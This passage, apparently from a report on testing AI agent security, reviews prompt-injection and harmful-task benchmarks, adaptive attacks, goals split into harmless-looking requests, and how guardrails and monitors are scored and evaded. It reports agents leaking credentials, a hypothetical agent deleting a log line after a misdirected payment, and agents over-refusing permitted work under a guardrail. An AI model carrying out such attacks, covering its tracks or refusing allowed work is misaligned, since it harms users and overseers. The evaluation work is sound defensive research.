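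An attack's success can depend heavily on where the planted text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same planted text, either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. Changing the entry point reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

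Testing only the tool output understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points across models, but by 65.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that installs tools from strangers needs both tests, though one that writes all its own tools might reasonably skip the second.

An attacker inside the workflow is harder to simulate, because the tester would first have to break in. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by inserting hostile text directly between two components of their research assistant and checking three later stages for its effects. They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. The resulting success rates apply only to attacks that have already entered the workflow. If the assistant would retrieve a planted document one time in ten, and the document then worked half the time, the attacker would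 succeed 5% of the time overall. Their assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and has no coordinating agent, but a tester could use the same method to alter a coordinating agent's messages.

### Attack success and utility under attack

AgentDojo tests the author's position. Each case pairs an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues define three rates:

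- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A program decides the outcome of each case by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

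Utility under attack falls when an attack disrupts the user's work, even if the attacker gains nothing else. If an agent has both a low attack success rate and low utility under attack, outsiders can stop it from doing the user's task but can rarely make it do what they want. Some later papers use a looser definition. *SecOPD* (2026) requires only that the user's task succeed, so a run in which the agent pays the right bill and then pays the attacker counts towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate.

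The benchmark's original results, from 2024, are out of date. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 7.5% against GPT-4o when it could use only the tools it had chosen before reading any untrusted text. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones accepted the attacker's goal and then failed to carry it out. The benchmark has since grown from 629 attack cases to 949 in version 1.2.1, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

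According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks of this kind had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They ran two adaptive attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and Google's additional defences switched on. A publicly available attack succeeded in 2 scenarios (2.5%), and their own, with a budget of 25 queries, succeeded in 6 (7.5%). The 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash also comes from AgentDojo in 2026. An AgentDojo score is therefore almost uninformative unless it is reported with the attack, the entry point and the defence.

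The scoring can also hide partial successes. One of the original goals required the agent to both make an expensive hotel booking and send out the user's personal data. Its success rate was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed rate, which also counts harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete details. The difference between the two rates is close to the distinction between attempts and crossings.

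An attack success rate of zero can also result from inaction. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default instructions, but its trajectories showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then instructed it to act without asking for clarification, so that they could measure its resistance to attack separately from its hesitation. An operator whose agent stops to ask in normal use should test it with that behavior in place, because it helps protect against attacks.

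*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers more attacker positions, with attacks through the user's prompt, tool responses, the agent's memory and its hidden instructions. The attacker first adds tools to the agent's list, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses them. AgentDojo's attacker has to work with the tools the agent already has, so the two benchmarks' success rates apply to attackers with different powers.

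The benchmark's original average was 46.91% across 13 models. This average depends heavily on the mix of attacks, since combined attacks succeeded 84.30% of the time and memory attacks 7.92%. ASB also combines usefulness and resistance in one number:

*net resilient performance = performance without an attack × (1 − attack success rate)*

An agent that resists attacks by doing nothing scores zero under the formula. But an agent that completes 80% of its tasks and falls for 25% of attacks scores 60%, the same as one that completes 60% and falls for none, even though few companies would consider the two equally suitable for making payments.

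*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,270 ASB attack cases against GPT-5.6 Terra without extra guardrails, and 44.6% succeeded. That is close to the average success rate from two years earlier, but the older average covers many models, and the rate for GPT-4o was 64.41%.

### Completing a harmful task

When the attacker is the user, there is often no legitimate task to protect, so the natural measure is how much of the harmful task the agent completes. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 variants. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools and has a harmless counterpart on the same subject.

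The main result is a harm score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Most of the marking uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent money to the right account, and a language model judges only narrow points. The second measure is the refusal rate, which counts a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point. As *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent may refuse only after several tool calls. A run can therefore count as a refusal even though the agent has already done part of the task.

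The two measures fit together roughly as

*harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × average score on tasks not refused*

With a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the harmful tasks and scored 84.2% on the rest, for an overall harm score of 72.7% (0.864 × 0.842). It scored 89.9% on the harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak removed most refusals without making the agent much less competent. Reporting refusals separately from competence is useful because a low harm score can mean either that an agent refuses or that it does the tasks badly, and the next model may well do them better.

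Those results also come from models that developers have long since replaced, but researchers still use the benchmark to compare defences. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested made agents refuse more of the harmless tasks, and that much of the lost performance came from those refusals rather than from failed attempts.

Newer agents can get low harm scores without refusing or obviously failing. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its screens. GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of harmful tasks at a low reasoning setting and in 0.2% at a high one. But the share of harmful-task runs that never finished rose from 26.0% to 94.7%, and at the high setting 74.7% of runs on harmless tasks didn't finish either. *SEAM* does not treat the near-zero rate as evidence of greater safety. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5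 at its low setting took the harmful action in 0.0% of harmful tasks and left only 0.4% of those runs unfinished, which is much better evidence that it stops on purpose.

### Rules that the operator wrote

AgentHarm's tasks are wrong for any agent to carry out. Most of the invoice company's limits instead cover actions that are not inherently harmful, such as emailing an outside address. *ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of rule for the software company Intuit. The researchers built ten simulated agents, including a coding assistant, a travel agent and a delivery drone, with 37 tools and 53 written guardrails in total. Each agent faced 14 attacks, and its score is the share it blocked.

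The 13 models tested were small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. Size predicted scores poorly, since a 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.54. These results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

The most widely noticed finding was a correlation of −0.38 between ASTRA scores and resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. Hazan and colleagues suggest that following an operator's rules may conflict with refusing universally harmful requests. But the correlation is negative only because of three Llama models, which blocked over 90% of jailbreaks but did poorly on ASTRA. Among the other ten models, it is about +0.65. Hazan told Help Net Security, in *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*, that the two abilities are not inherently contradictory and that some models were bad at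 both. The safer conclusion is that a good jailbreak score doesn't guarantee a good ASTRA score.

ASTRA's score isn't a breakout rate either, because one of the four kinds of violation it counts is calling a tool that doesn't exist or giving a tool invalid inputs. Such a call may crash a system, but it doesn't take the workflow across a boundary. Each scenario also has only one legitimate request, so the test can barely detect an agent that blocks attacks by refusing nearly everything. An operator can fix both problems by adding scenarios to the framework. The invoice company, for example, could add its own four limits and a few hundred ordinary invoices.

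### One guardrail system on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues, at Oracle, compared guardrails on single agents and on teams of agents. Their own system, MAS-Guard, has two layers. One sits inside each agent and checks user inputs, tool results and proposed actions. The other checks the messages between agents against a written description of each agent's role, including what the agent may receive, send and do. Either layer can allow an event, block it, send the agent feedback, or ask the user to confirm.

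They tested it on four multi-agent benchmarks and two single-agent ones. Attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Terra were:

| Benchmark | What the attacker wants | No added guardrail | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | To hijack or disrupt a team, or extract its data | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | To make a team leak sensitive data | 23.1% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS | To misuse a team, including through rogue agents | 7.6% | 2.5% |
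| OmniLeak | To extract records through a coordinated team | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | To make one agent run a malicious tool | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| OverThink | To make one agent waste effort on reasoning | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| All cases | | 27.1% | 4.8% |

The overall rate fell from 27.1–30.9% to 4.2–8.8% across the three models tested. Kachuee and colleagues required that performance on attack-free tasks stay above the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval. With 1,850 such tasks, that permits a loss of around two percentage points. MAS-Guard met this condition with all three models. Some rival defences blocked more attacks on particular benchmarks but did not meet the condition. ToolSafe, for example, cut attack success on Agent Security Bench to 4.3% but reduced performance on attack-free tasks by more than the condition allowed.

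The overall figure includes OverThink, which supplies 35% of the attack cases. Its attacker only slows the agent down, which isn't a breakout because it crosses no boundary. Excluding OverThink, the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra falls from about 23.0% to 7.5%, a reduction of 68% rather than the published 82%. The overall figure also mixes yes-or-no results with severity scores, because each benchmark keeps its own definition of success.

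When the layers were switched on one at a time, the checks inside each agent provided nearly all the protection on the two single-agent benchmarks but hardly helped on ACIArena, where attack success was still 23.8%. Adding checks on the meaning of messages between agents halved it to 12.0%. Fixed rules about who may contact whom, used alone, lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. A guardrail that works well on a single agent may therefore offer almost no protection against an attack that spreads between agents.

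These results have limits when applied to a captured coordinating agent. MAS-Guard allows for compromised agents, but it assumes that the software carrying messages between them is trustworthy and lets the guardrail inspect everything. The benchmark totals don't separate attacks that start from the coordinating agent, so they can't show whether control of that agent is more useful to an attacker than control of any other. Kachuee and colleagues measured utility only in attack-free runs, so a workflow that blocks every attack by abandoning the user's task would look perfect on their figures.

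### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

All the MAS-Guard results come from attacks that existed before the guardrail did. A defence can pass such a test by recognising the wording of familiar attacks, and the result would look the same as real resistance. Ghosh and colleagues describe results on fixed attack sets as an upper bound on a system's security. These tests can show that a system is weak, but not that it would withstand attacks no one has tried yet.

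Ma and colleagues compared fixed attacks with an adaptive attacker that revises its text after seeing whether earlier versions worked. They tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacker had a 28.0% success rate. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, and only one of them, Progent, did the same against the adaptive attacker.

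Defences that limit what the agent may do generally worked better than those that try to recognise hostile text, but they need a clear statement of what the user wants. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine what it should do. A guardrail can check a payment against the request "Pay $1,900 to this supplier", but it has very little to check against when the request is "deal with this email". An operator comparing defences should therefore test them on requests as vague as the ones its staff write.

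The attacker's ability also matters. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to trigger a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. They varied the model behind the attack and the number of queries it could send to the target. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 |
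|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

An evaluator who used only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted everything. Attacks that people wrote for a public Gray Swan competition give a similar impression, succeeding less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. However, the 34% figure does not predict how Google's products would fare, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the model. The tool calls were also mostly harmless, which gave the model less reason for suspicion than a request to send money to a stranger would.

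They deliberately chose harmless goals because a model may refuse an instruction for being dangerous, yet obey any other instruction from the same source. Tests that use only alarming goals can't show whether a model refused because of the goal or because of the source. Debenedetti and colleagues saw hints of this effect in 2024, when attacks seldom succeeded if the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a security code.

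### Success for a given budget

A single success rate is incomplete if success depends on how hard the attacker tries. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rises from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. That is a 50- to 60-fold increase, though still less than the 9.5% that 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would produce. Which rate is relevant depends on whether a company blocks a sender after one suspicious message or lets anybody keep trying.

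Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios that withstand the first *k* adaptive attempts. AgentHarm similarly reports the highest harm score in five tries. With a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 averaged 67.4% per try and reached 90.8% on its best of five, while GPT-4o rose from 70.7% to 83.7%. Mistral Large 2 looked slightly safer than GPT-4o on one try but was less safe over five, because its behaviour varied more.

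A report should give both the number of attempts and the number of queries, which are easy to confuse. An attempt is aimed at the real target, where the operator might notice it, while a query may go to a copy of the agent that the attacker runs privately. If an attacker practises on a copy hundreds of times and then sends one email, the victim can see only one attempt. The report should also state whether the attacker had a copy to practise on. For a widely sold product, it is safer to assume that the attacker had one.

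Time matters most to attackers who can't practise. A supplier who sends one invoice a week would need almost two years to make 100 attempts, and the company would probably change its model or its prompts in the meantime. A user with a chat window could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. An operator can't judge which of these attackers a test represents without knowing how much time the test allowed.

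Different attack budgets can be compared by cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed for hacking tests. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the Kurakin test succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios. If every failed search used all 320 queries, each success took roughly 700 to 900 queries. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a query, a success would cost $70 to $90, plus the cost of running the attacking model. This would deter someone who wants to redirect a $50 refund but not someone after a $7,400 invoice.

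Counting queries alone would miss the attacking model's contribution, since 150 queries produced no successes for one attacker and 13 for another. The most informative report would plot success against total cost, with separate curves for weaker and stronger attackers, and mark where the search stopped.

### A harmful goal in harmless pieces

Every rate so far assumes that someone can point to the request or action that was wrong. An attacker who splits a goal into harmless-looking requests can remove that evidence. Suppose the invoice company lets employees look up the prices it pays any one supplier, but forbids them to compile the whole list for outsiders. An employee working for a competitor asks about one supplier per session, 40 times. A tester simulates 50 such employees, and 30 of them end up with the full list:

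| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that break a rule by themselves | 0 of 2,000 (0%) |
| Employees who obtain the full list | 30 of 50 (60%) |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign, partly by presenting the work as separate, innocent-looking tasks. When each request looks innocent, a classifier that judges one request at a time would flag nothing, and its operator might conclude that nobody had attacked.

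The older benchmarks can't measure this. AgentHarm's tasks take several steps, but the user states the whole malicious goal in one prompt and can't send another. ASTRA can support custom multi-turn attacks, but Hazan told Help Net Security that the existing version doesn't include them. One reason Kurakin and colleagues give for testing harmless tool calls is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole, but they score each call separately.

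Newer tests score longer stretches of behaviour. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) ran 13 models through long tasks with tools and reports most of its results per complete trajectory instead of per turn. Unsafe failures accumulated during the interactions, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed some of them. *BLINDSPOT* also separately measures agents that refuse and then fail later in the same run. SEAM focuses on harm that an agent can recognise only by connecting what it has read on different screens.

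Scoring complete trajectories can still miss an attack spread over several runs, because each trajectory covers only one run. The employee in the example would produce 40 trajectories, all clean. To catch the pattern, a tester has to define the whole goal in advance, link the sessions (and possibly several accounts) that contribute to it, and check what the attacker has obtained by the end. The test also needs honest users with similar habits, such as an accountant who looks up the same 40 suppliers for an annual review, to check that the guardrail doesn't stop them too.

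Whether the successful employees caused breakouts depends on the company's rules. If the company limits how much of the list one person may collect and has something meant to enforce that limit, the request that takes an employee over it is a crossing, as the second $3,700 payment was. If the rules cover only single lookups, no guardrail applied to the total, and the 60% measures a flaw in the design.

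### When the attacker deceives the user

In AgentDojo, the user is honest and the material the agent reads is hostile, while in AgentHarm the user is hostile and makes a plainly malicious request. Neither design covers Anthropic's internal exercise, in which an honest user passed on an attacker's request and Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Guardrails based on intent compare what the agent is doing with what the user seems to want. In this case the two matched, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. MAS-Guard includes a check on whether the user's intent supports a proposed action, and that check could also miss an attack that the user directs. Its separate rules against passing on credentials might help in a team of agents.

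The 96% is the success rate of one request repeated 25 times, and it can't be compared with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, which covers many attacks that mostly failed. The 96% shows that this request worked reliably, but not how many other requests would work or how often an employee would agree to run one. To measure the overall risk, a tester would also have to record how many employees pass the request on.

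Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them. Testers of such a workflow should therefore run the same cases with the model alone, then add the classifier, then add the network and file limits, and publish the attack success rate at each stage. A single rate for the complete system could look excellent even if the model and classifier stopped nothing, and the operator would find out only after somebody relaxed the network and file limits.

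The test material also needs to be contained. When the researchers posted the working request in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

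## Measuring how well the guardrail catches and stops breakouts

The tests described so far measure the agent or the attacker, with the guardrail as one of the test conditions. To test the guardrail itself, an evaluator collects runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe and counts how many of each the guardrail stops. A guardrail that scores very well on such a benchmark can still give its operator too many false alarms, or correctly flag an unsafe run one step too late.

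### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, compared seven guardrails, including their own, on trajectories from four benchmarks. Each guardrail checks the agent's proposed actions and either lets them pass or intervenes. A trajectory counts as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step. Four measures follow:

- **Recall** = flagged unsafe trajectories ÷ all unsafe trajectories
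- **False positive rate** = flagged safe trajectories ÷ all safe trajectories
- **Precision** = flagged unsafe trajectories ÷ all flagged trajectories
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lin and colleagues report recall as "safety rate". F1 combines precision and recall, and is low when either is low. The same formulas work for single steps, with "step" in place of "trajectory".

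Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less useful when unsafe cases are the minority. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on 1,220 proposed tool calls from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier built for chat, caught 1.7% of the unsafe calls but had an accuracy of 70.6%, slightly below the 71.1% that a guardrail would get by never raising an alarm.

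### The base rate

Suppose that 10 of the invoice company's 10,000 monthly runs contain a breakout. The company installs a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and gets these results:

| | Breakout | No breakout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Precision is 9 out of 109, or 8%, so staff reviewing the alarms will find about eleven false ones for every real one. F1 is 15%.

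On a benchmark where half the runs are unsafe, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 94%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which is the share of runs that are unsafe:

*precision = rp ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]*

Here *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the base rate. Raising recall to 100% would increase the company's precision only from 8% to 9%, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.09% would increase it to 50%. When breakouts are rare, the false positive rate therefore matters most to the people handling the alarms, though recall still determines how many breakouts get through.

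Small benchmarks can't measure a false positive rate that low. DreamGuard had a false positive rate of 3.7% on SafetyDrift, one of the four benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used. All the recall and false positive rates they report for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories and that the 3.7% was a single false alarm.

The false positive rate can also change sharply on new data. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on SafetyDrift and kept them for the other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the false positive rate rose to 29.4%, but F1 was still a respectable 74.9% because about half the trajectories were unsafe. At the invoice company, the same rates would produce around 2,900 false alarms and 8 real ones a month.

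Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. One person could review 109 runs a month, or about five each working day. If the guardrail cancels payments automatically, about 100 legitimate payments a month will fail.

### Single steps and whole trajectories

A guardrail has many chances to raise an alarm during a trajectory, rightly or wrongly, so a 1% false positive rate per action is very different from a 1% rate per run. If each invoice run has 20 actions, the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of safe actions, and the errors are independent, about 18% of safe runs will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep the rate for whole runs at 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.05% per action.

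Recall rises with trajectory length for the same reason. A guardrail that misses the unsafe action may still flag something else in the trajectory, and the whole trajectory then counts as caught.

DreamGuard gives every action a risk score. To set the alarm threshold, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it. This controls the share of safe runs that trigger a false alarm, provided that live runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

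A guardrail can also do well on single steps and badly on whole trajectories, or the reverse, because it was trained for a different task. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails at both levels. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained to judge single tool calls, averaged an F1 of 79.9% on steps and 58.4% on trajectories. AgentDoG, which diagnoses completed runs, averaged 61.1% on steps and 77.8% on trajectories.

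These averages exaggerate the contrast, because Zheng and colleagues used different benchmarks for steps and trajectories. TS-Guard's F1 was about 77% on two of the three trajectory benchmarks and 21.8% on the third, which accounts for most of its shortfall. Operators should still ask for step-level results if the guardrail will check actions before they run, and trajectory-level results if it will audit logs overnight.

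### An alarm after the crossing

In run 7725 of the invoice example, the coordinating agent deleted a log line after the payment went to the wrong account. If a guardrail raised its first alarm at the deletion, the run would still count as a success under trajectory-level recall.

Lin and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure, the share of unsafe trajectories in which the guardrail intervenes before the hazard step. The hazard step is the earliest step whose action would directly cause a hazardous outcome. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, flagged 67.4% of AgentDojo's unsafe trajectories but intervened before the hazard step in only 0.6%.

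That result looks worse than it is. A guardrail that checks an action before it runs can still prevent the harm at the hazard step itself, but the stricter measure gives no credit for this. The published rates don't separate alarms at the hazard step from later ones, so Llama Guard 4's true prevention rate could be anywhere between 0.6% and 67.4%. A more useful measure would be

*prevention recall = unsafe runs stopped at or before the first crossing ÷ all unsafe runs*

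with later alarms in a separate column. Those alarms can still limit the damage, but they belong under detection.

An early alarm prevents a crossing only if the guardrail also delays or blocks the action, so logging a warning is not enough. One of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A guardrail can also intervene early simply by intervening all the time. When Lin and colleagues removed one of DreamGuard's two training stages, the share of unsafe runs stopped before the hazard step rose from 34.8% to 63.0% on the ASSE-Security benchmark, but the false positive rate rose from 9.8% to 92.0%.

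On the three benchmarks without ready-made step labels, two reviewers chose exactly the same step as the start of the hazard in 80–88% of cases. A one-step disagreement can change whether an alarm counts as preventing the crossing or as late, so a report on timing should include this agreement rate.

### Why guardrails weaken under prompt injection

Mou and colleagues compared guardrails on three sets of tool calls. In the set from AgentHarm, the user asks for something malicious. In the sets from Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, the danger comes mainly from planted instructions. The table shows recall for four of the models they tested. The last column is calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

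| Guardrail | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo | Safe AgentDojo calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% | 7% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were trained to recognise harmful text, which malicious requests contain plenty of. In a prompt injection attack, the user's request is harmless and the resulting tool call often looks routine. For example, a $1,900 payment is unsafe only because a stranger rather than the user asked for it, so the guardrail has to identify where the instruction came from. A good score on harmful prompts is very weak evidence that a guardrail can do this.

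GPT-4o had the opposite problem on AgentDojo. It caught every unsafe call but also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones, so its perfect recall would be nearly useless in practice.

For each call, TS-Guard judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. Its results are much better, but Mou and colleagues trained it partly on other domains of Agent Security Bench, so AgentDojo is the fairer test. All these attacks were also fixed in advance, so TS-Guard's recall would probably be no higher against an adaptive attacker.

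### The same action with a different history

Some violations can't be detected from the action alone, like the second $3,700 payment in the invoice example. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, October 2026) calls this state-dependent risk. It pairs each such violation with a safe "twin" that ends in the same action but has a different history. For example, in one version of a task a manager has approved the document that the agent sends, and in the other nobody has.

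Cong and colleagues use several measures:

- **Outcome violation rate** is the share of workflows whose outcome breaks the policy.
- **Residual risk** is the share of risky trajectories in which the guardrail neither blocks the violating action nor otherwise removes the violation. They report it overall and separately for risks visible within a short stretch, risks visible in the final action, and state-dependent risks.
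- **Task success rate** is the share of tasks that the agent completes.
- **Benign admission** is the share of safe twins that the guardrail lets through.
- **State-reconstruction gain** is the detection rate of an auditor that reconstructs the workflow's state from its history, minus that of a checker that sees only the final action.
- **Constant-action specificity** is the share of safe twins that the auditor correctly accepts.

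The first two can give opposite impressions of the same guardrail:

| Guardrail | Outcome violation rate | State-dependent residual risk | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rules applied to each step | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rules applied to the trajectory | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| A language model as judge | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GuardAgent | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

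GuardAgent, which uses a second agent to check the first one's actions, has an outcome violation rate of 0.03 but a residual risk of 0.39. The figures differ partly because the first covers workflows of every kind, including those with obvious violations that GuardAgent handles well, while the second covers only state-dependent cases. Residual risk also includes proposed actions that would break the policy if carried out, such as sending out a marketing draft that contains confidential prices, whereas an outcome violation must already have happened.

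The first measure can be misleading, because the step rules cut outcome violations from 0.87 to 0.10 without catching any state-dependent cases. The trajectory rules had access to the earlier steps and still missed 92% of them. The guardrail has to track the relevant facts, such as who approved what and how much the workflow has already paid.

The auditor detected 96% of the state-dependent violations, compared with 9% for a checker that saw only the final action. The auditor is itself a language model, GPT-4o mini, so its mistakes affect every residual risk score. It agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and accepted 94% of the safe twins.

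Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of trajectories from a real company's marketing agent. The outcome violation rate was only 0.08, but residual risk was 0.61, which by their definition means 61% of risky trajectories, not of everything the agent did. They replayed the flagged actions in a sandbox and counted only those that would have broken the policy, so the gap between the two measures is more convincing than if it rested on the auditor's opinion alone.

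### What protection costs

A guardrail could achieve perfect recall by stopping every run, so evaluators also need to measure how much legitimate work it prevents and how long it makes people wait.

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured the first drawback in detail. AgentGuard consists of 15 sets of instructions drawn from past failures of coding agents. The agent loads the relevant sets before it acts, but AgentGuard doesn't block any actions. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with AgentGuard and three times without it. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

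The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. "Abnormal" includes unsupported claims in reports as well as actions outside the task's scope, so this share isn't a breakout rate. The share of runs in which the agent completed all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3.

Over-refusal was a clearer drawback. In 58 of the 300 guarded runs (19.3%), the agent abandoned work that was still allowed, possible and safe, which it never did without AgentGuard. The share of fully successful runs still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, because success also required avoiding the trap. The benefit would be smaller on ordinary tasks without traps, and the test did not measure how much over-refusal would remain on them. The reviewers could also see which runs had AgentGuard's instructions, which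 may have influenced their judgements.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate of new failures with three checks that intercept tool calls. When a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to two chances to correct the call. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks fixed 30 of 151 scenarios that had failed before and broke 2 of 429 that had passed, for a published false positive rate of 0.5%.

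The 30 in 151 (19.9%) is a recovery rate, not recall, because it counts tasks that ended well rather than errors the checks detected. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a required tool, so the result is weak evidence about breakouts. Some of the 30 might also have passed on a second try without the checks. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform was one of the three in the benchmark.

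Tests with a live agent can measure both how much safer a guardrail makes the agent and how much less useful. Lin and colleagues tested several guardrails on a GPT-5.1 agent, using 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guardrail, the agent was safe in 9 of the unsafe cases and useful in 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it was safe in 35 and useful in 47. TS-Guard was slightly behind, with 32 safe and 47 useful. With SafePred, which uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action, the agent was safe in 20 and useful in 35.

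Correcting an agent may disrupt its legitimate work less than stopping it. Mou and colleagues fed TS-Guard's explanations back to the agent and let it continue. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under prompt injection completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. The increase in completed tasks makes sense because a successful injection distracts the agent from the user's work, but it wouldn't appear in runs without an attack.

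Delay varies more than any other overhead. In Lin and colleagues' tests, DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check and GuardAgent took about 6 seconds. On an invoice run with 20 actions, DreamGuard would add about half a second and GuardAgent about two minutes. The invoice company could accept two minutes, but someone waiting for a coding agent might switch the guardrail off. In the marketing audit, Cong and colleagues' auditor had a median delay of 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action. At that price, checking 20 actions per run for 10,000 runs a month would cost $560.

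### Human approval, auto mode and honeytokens

Anthropic has published a percentage for each of three quite different guardrails. Two of the percentages are 93%, but they measure different things.

| Guardrail | Published result | Share of what? | Main missing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval in Claude Code | About 93% approved | All requests shown to users | Share of harmful requests that users refuse |
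| Claude Code's auto mode | About 83% caught | "Overeager" actions | Share of complete breakouts stopped |
| Honeytokens | 93% interrupted | Sandbox escapes in replayed tests | False positive rate in ordinary work |

The approval rate doesn't measure how often users miss harmful requests, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose users see 1,000 requests, approve 930 and refuse 70. If 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, the 70 refusals might include all of them or none, so the users' recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To measure recall, an operator would have to mix some harmful requests in with the ordinary ones, with the harmful actions disabled, and count how many of those requests users refuse.

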